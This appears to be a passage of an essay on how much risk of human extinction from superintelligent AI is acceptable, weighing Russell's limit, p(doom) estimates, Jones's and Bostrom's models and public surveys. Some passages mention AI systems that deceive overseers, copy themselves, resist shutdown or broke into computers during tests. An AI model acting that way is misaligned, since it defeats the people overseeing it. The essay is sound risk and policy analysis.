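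### Russell's limit

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) reports Russell's argument:

1. An acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is about 1 in 10 million a year.
2. Extinction would be far worse, so an acceptable chance of it is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year.
3. The heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%.
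4. AI systems are therefore 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

Russell gave a second basis for the limit in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept about 1 in 100 million a year. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* cites Toby Ord's estimate of about one in a million for extinction by an asteroid. Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years, so it also works out to about 1 in 100 million a year.

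The first premise is stricter than real nuclear regulation. The NRC's core-damage goal of once in 10,000 reactor-years is a thousand times more lenient than Russell's figure. But starting from actual rules would not help the AI companies. ONR's standard is that accidents killing 100 or more people should happen less often than once in 100,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed all 8.2 billion people would have to be rarer than once in 8 trillion years.

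Most published estimates do not give a yearly risk, so they need converting. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1% a year

That is a million times Russell's limit and a hundred times HSE's limit for the risk an industrial plant may impose on a member of the public. Even someone who thinks Russell's limit absurdly strict would therefore have to call this risk intolerable.

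| Estimate | As given | Per year | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% within ten years | Over 1% | Over 1,000,000 |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2%, no date | 0.18% | 180,000 |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5%, no date | 0.05% | 50,000 |
| Forecasters with good records, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 5,000 |

The table spreads the two undated estimates evenly over a century. The researchers' figures also include outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. The last row comes from a forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023).

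Some well-known estimates don't belong in the table because they aren't specifically about extinction. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

### What the estimates rest on

None of these figures comes from accident records or a fault tree. Russell said it was very difficult to estimate the risk in a scientifically reliable way, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He described another expert's 25% as a best guess based on the technology, the state of safety research and the likelihood of regulation. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

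The answers also depend on who is asked and how. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the source of the 2023 figures, found that, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assumed the point of view of people who already feared extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported a median answer of about 50% when the audience at a public event at Harvard was asked a similar question. That audience was probably more worried than most people.

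Experts' estimates of the risk range from under 1% (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least worried. They may be underestimating a danger they have not studied, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it.

These weaknesses are good reasons not to rely on any one figure, but they do not make the risk small. Suppose you are 99% sure that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, and give only a 1% chance that Hubinger's estimate is right:

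0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

That is still 10,000 times Russell's limit and equal to HSE's limit for the public. To get below Russell's limit, you would have to be 99.9999% sure that Hubinger is wrong.

By this arithmetic, any technology would be unacceptable if somebody had a frightening theory about it, which is why the German court asked for a coherent account of how the CERN experiments could destroy the world. The account of how AI could cause human extinction is more developed. A system that can deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down might pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and developers have seen some of this behaviour in tests. The last step, from people losing control of such a system to the system killing everyone, remains speculative.

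Russell's limit has a practical weakness, because no developer could prove that a new kind of AI met it. The chance of a mistake in any safety argument is far greater than 1 in 100 million. Applied literally, the limit would ban superintelligence until people understood such systems far better than they do now. Russell might welcome a ban, but the case for it then depends on whether the benefits of superintelligence could justify the danger.

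### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tried to calculate how much danger the benefits could justify. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of extinction. People should keep using it until consumption reaches the level *c\** at which

v(c\*) = g/δ

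Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. Another year of AI brings growth worth *g* and an expected loss of life worth δ × v(c). As people get richer, v(c) rises because they have more to lose, and eventually the expected loss exceeds the gain from growth.

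Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which matches Hubinger's estimate. Then g/δ is 10, and people should use AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so they should not use AI at all.

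Jones's second version treats the danger as a single gamble when people first adopt the AI. It also lets AI improve medicine. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, with death rates halved |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, respectively. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk because extinction also takes away years of life. Jones discounts future years by 1% each and assumes that 1% of people die each year, so a life is worth about 1/0.02, or 50, present years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so people would break even at a 25% risk of extinction, before counting any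 extra income.

Economic growth alone therefore cannot justify Hubinger's 10% risk, unless people value extra wealth much more than economists usually assume. The risk could be acceptable in the model if AI doubled human lifespans.

Jones warns that the yearly risks are "completely made up" and does not claim to know whether to stop AI. His model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the technology is less dangerous. *The AI Dilemma*, an online extension of Jones's paper, adds the option of waiting, and its corrected calculations show that pausing is best under some assumptions. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and their view would lower the acceptable risk. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he found that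 under most assumptions it would be worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk. If the present risk could be reduced cheaply, even an economist who would accept some risk of extinction has reason to object to it.

### The cost of delay to people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives longer life as the main reason to develop superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He rejects Russell's comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will soon die without it.

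He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Waiting may still be worthwhile if safety research is reducing the danger. A person with an average of 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch for each year it is delayed. If research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year, then at a risk of 50%, a year's work removes five percentage points, which outweighs the chance of dying during the delay. At 20%, it removes only two points. The delay then also takes away about two points, because it adds a 2.5% chance of missing a launch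 that has an 80% chance of succeeding. On these assumptions, people should wait around nine years for the risk to fall from 50% to 20%, then launch.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before release, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from speed, and giving their interests extra weight would shorten the wait further.

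The argument shows a real harm that supporters of a long delay have to accept. If superintelligence really would end ageing, each year of delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. However, the patient in the surgery comparison should be humanity, rather than the people now alive. Those people will all die, but humanity will not die with them, because children replace their parents. Jonas allowed a leader to stake everything to avert a disaster, but here the stake includes a future that ageing does not threaten. A patient also consents to surgery, whereas superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone, including people who had refused them.

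Adding up life expectancy leads to another strange result. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. If nobody knew in advance who would survive, each person's prospects would improve slightly, and the killing would be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest formula. This is an extreme case of the old dispute about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects or by what happens to the victims.

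Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for other work. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that anyone choosing the best date overall must consider other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström is nearer than most people to the age at which Bostrom's argument should appeal to self-interest.

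### How much risk the public would accept

Michael Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Under Bostrom's formula, a 33% risk would be acceptable for the extra 20 years alone.

In another question, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported delays of even 50 years. With Bostrom's assumptions, the ten-year delay is a bad bargain:

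Launch now: 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years

Wait ten years: 9 + (0.78 × 0.995 × 1,400) ≈ 1,094 years

The 9 is the average number of years lived during the delay, and 0.78 is the chance of surviving it. Most respondents therefore chose an option that would reduce the average person's life expectancy by more than 230 years if Bostrom is right about medicine. They may doubt that anyone will live to 1,400, or they may care about people not yet born. In addition, the question about delay was about the risk, not a possible cure for ageing.

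Noetel also reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Respondents could demand that standard without considering what they would have to give up for it. The answers about 1% and 5% are better evidence because those questions mentioned such a tradeoff.

Polling suggests that Americans see the risk as less urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll came before Coxon's resignation in September made the danger widely known. Voters who don't make AI a priority also haven't necessarily agreed to the risk, since they may think they can do nothing about it.

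Russell wants governments to set "acceptable levels of risk" for each kind of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that several groups should set such limits together.

### Would one company's restraint matter?

Developers can accept all of this and still say that one company stopping by itself would achieve little. Russell partly agrees. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he believes every chief executive of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the chief executive.

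Even a small change in the risk of extinction greatly changes the expected number of deaths. If one company's withdrawal reduced the yearly risk from 1% to 0.99%, it would prevent 820,000 expected deaths a year. A careful company's withdrawal could also cause deaths on that scale if it helped a careless company.

Either way, the developers' argument applies only to a company acting alone. A government can restrain all the companies in its territory, and several governments can act together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring companies to disclose more, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

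Bostrom lists ways such a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret or military programmes, where fewer people can check it. Enforcement might require oppressive surveillance. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance dangerously fast when the pause ended. These are strong objections to a careless pause, but they do not justify letting each company decide how much risk to impose on everyone. Any treaty would need inspections that could detect cheating.

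### Slower change and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the idea that a single launch would either save or kill everyone. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, a hospital has to test a new tool, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, however capable the tool is.

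They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. In their view, society's resilience is the most neglected defence, and institutions need reform to provide it.

If they are right about the pace, people will have time to notice failures and correct them, as they did with steam boilers. Resilience also has an advantage over Russell's limit because people can improve vaccine production or repair vulnerable software without knowing the probability of an attack. These defences work whichever company's model causes the harm, even if the model was stolen.

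The case for resilience is strongest for disasters that leave most of society working. Resilience offers less protection against a system that anticipates the defences, and none after extinction. Slow adoption by organisations may not hold back an AI company, which can use its own models at once. METR found that Anthropic's research may already be moving nearly twice as fast, which is a reason for caution about relying on that delay. Governments should invest in resilience whatever view they take of extinction, but it cannot replace limits on the most dangerous systems.

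### How AI compares with older hazards

Russell bases his argument about AI on an analogy with nuclear reactors, so it depends partly on how similar the two are. Ordinary AI products and superintelligence differ in how closely they resemble reactors, and the comparison here is with superintelligence.

The evidence on need favours waiting to build superintelligence. People would starve without ammonia, but nobody yet depends on superintelligence. Bostrom can answer that dying people need it, and if it could cure them, the need would be as great as any in history. But that benefit is still a forecast, and less dangerous AI may provide part of it. Jones mentions that AI already helps with research on proteins and new drugs.

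Engineers can usually put a limit on how bad an industrial accident could be, although they sometimes get it wrong. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Physics still limited the blast, but nobody has shown a comparable limit for a system that can plan and copy itself. Sceptics are right that the path to extinction is unproven, but the evidence on whether the harm can be limited favours Russell.

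Developers have already learned from models that deceived testers or broke into real computers, so the evidence favours the optimists' view that people can learn from AI accidents, provided they survive and notice them. Russell has the stronger case on a final loss of control, because nobody would be able to use the lesson afterwards. Small failures may also teach little about a much more capable system. According to Russell, quoted by NDTV, a chief executive privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would make governments regulate. A safety policy should not depend on such a disaster happening first or being small enough to survive.

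A woman living downwind of a chlorine plant could move if she could afford to, but nobody could escape human extinction by moving. A dying patient cannot opt out of a ban on superintelligence either, so both choices impose something on people who disagree. But the ban would leave the patient with a disease that nobody gave them, while launching a superintelligence would expose healthy people to a new danger. Under most theories of rights, imposing a risk is harder to justify than failing to remove one, which supports Russell.

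Extinction would kill AI developers too, whereas the owners of a chemical plant can live out of its range. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but sharing a risk does not excuse imposing it on others. The gains may be shared much less equally than the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged users and the public most vulnerable, and held developers and governments mainly responsible. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* said that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. Cures for ageing could spread the gains far more widely, and the poorest and sickest people might then gain most. No developer has yet made a binding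 promise that the gains would be shared this way, so the present evidence favours the critics.
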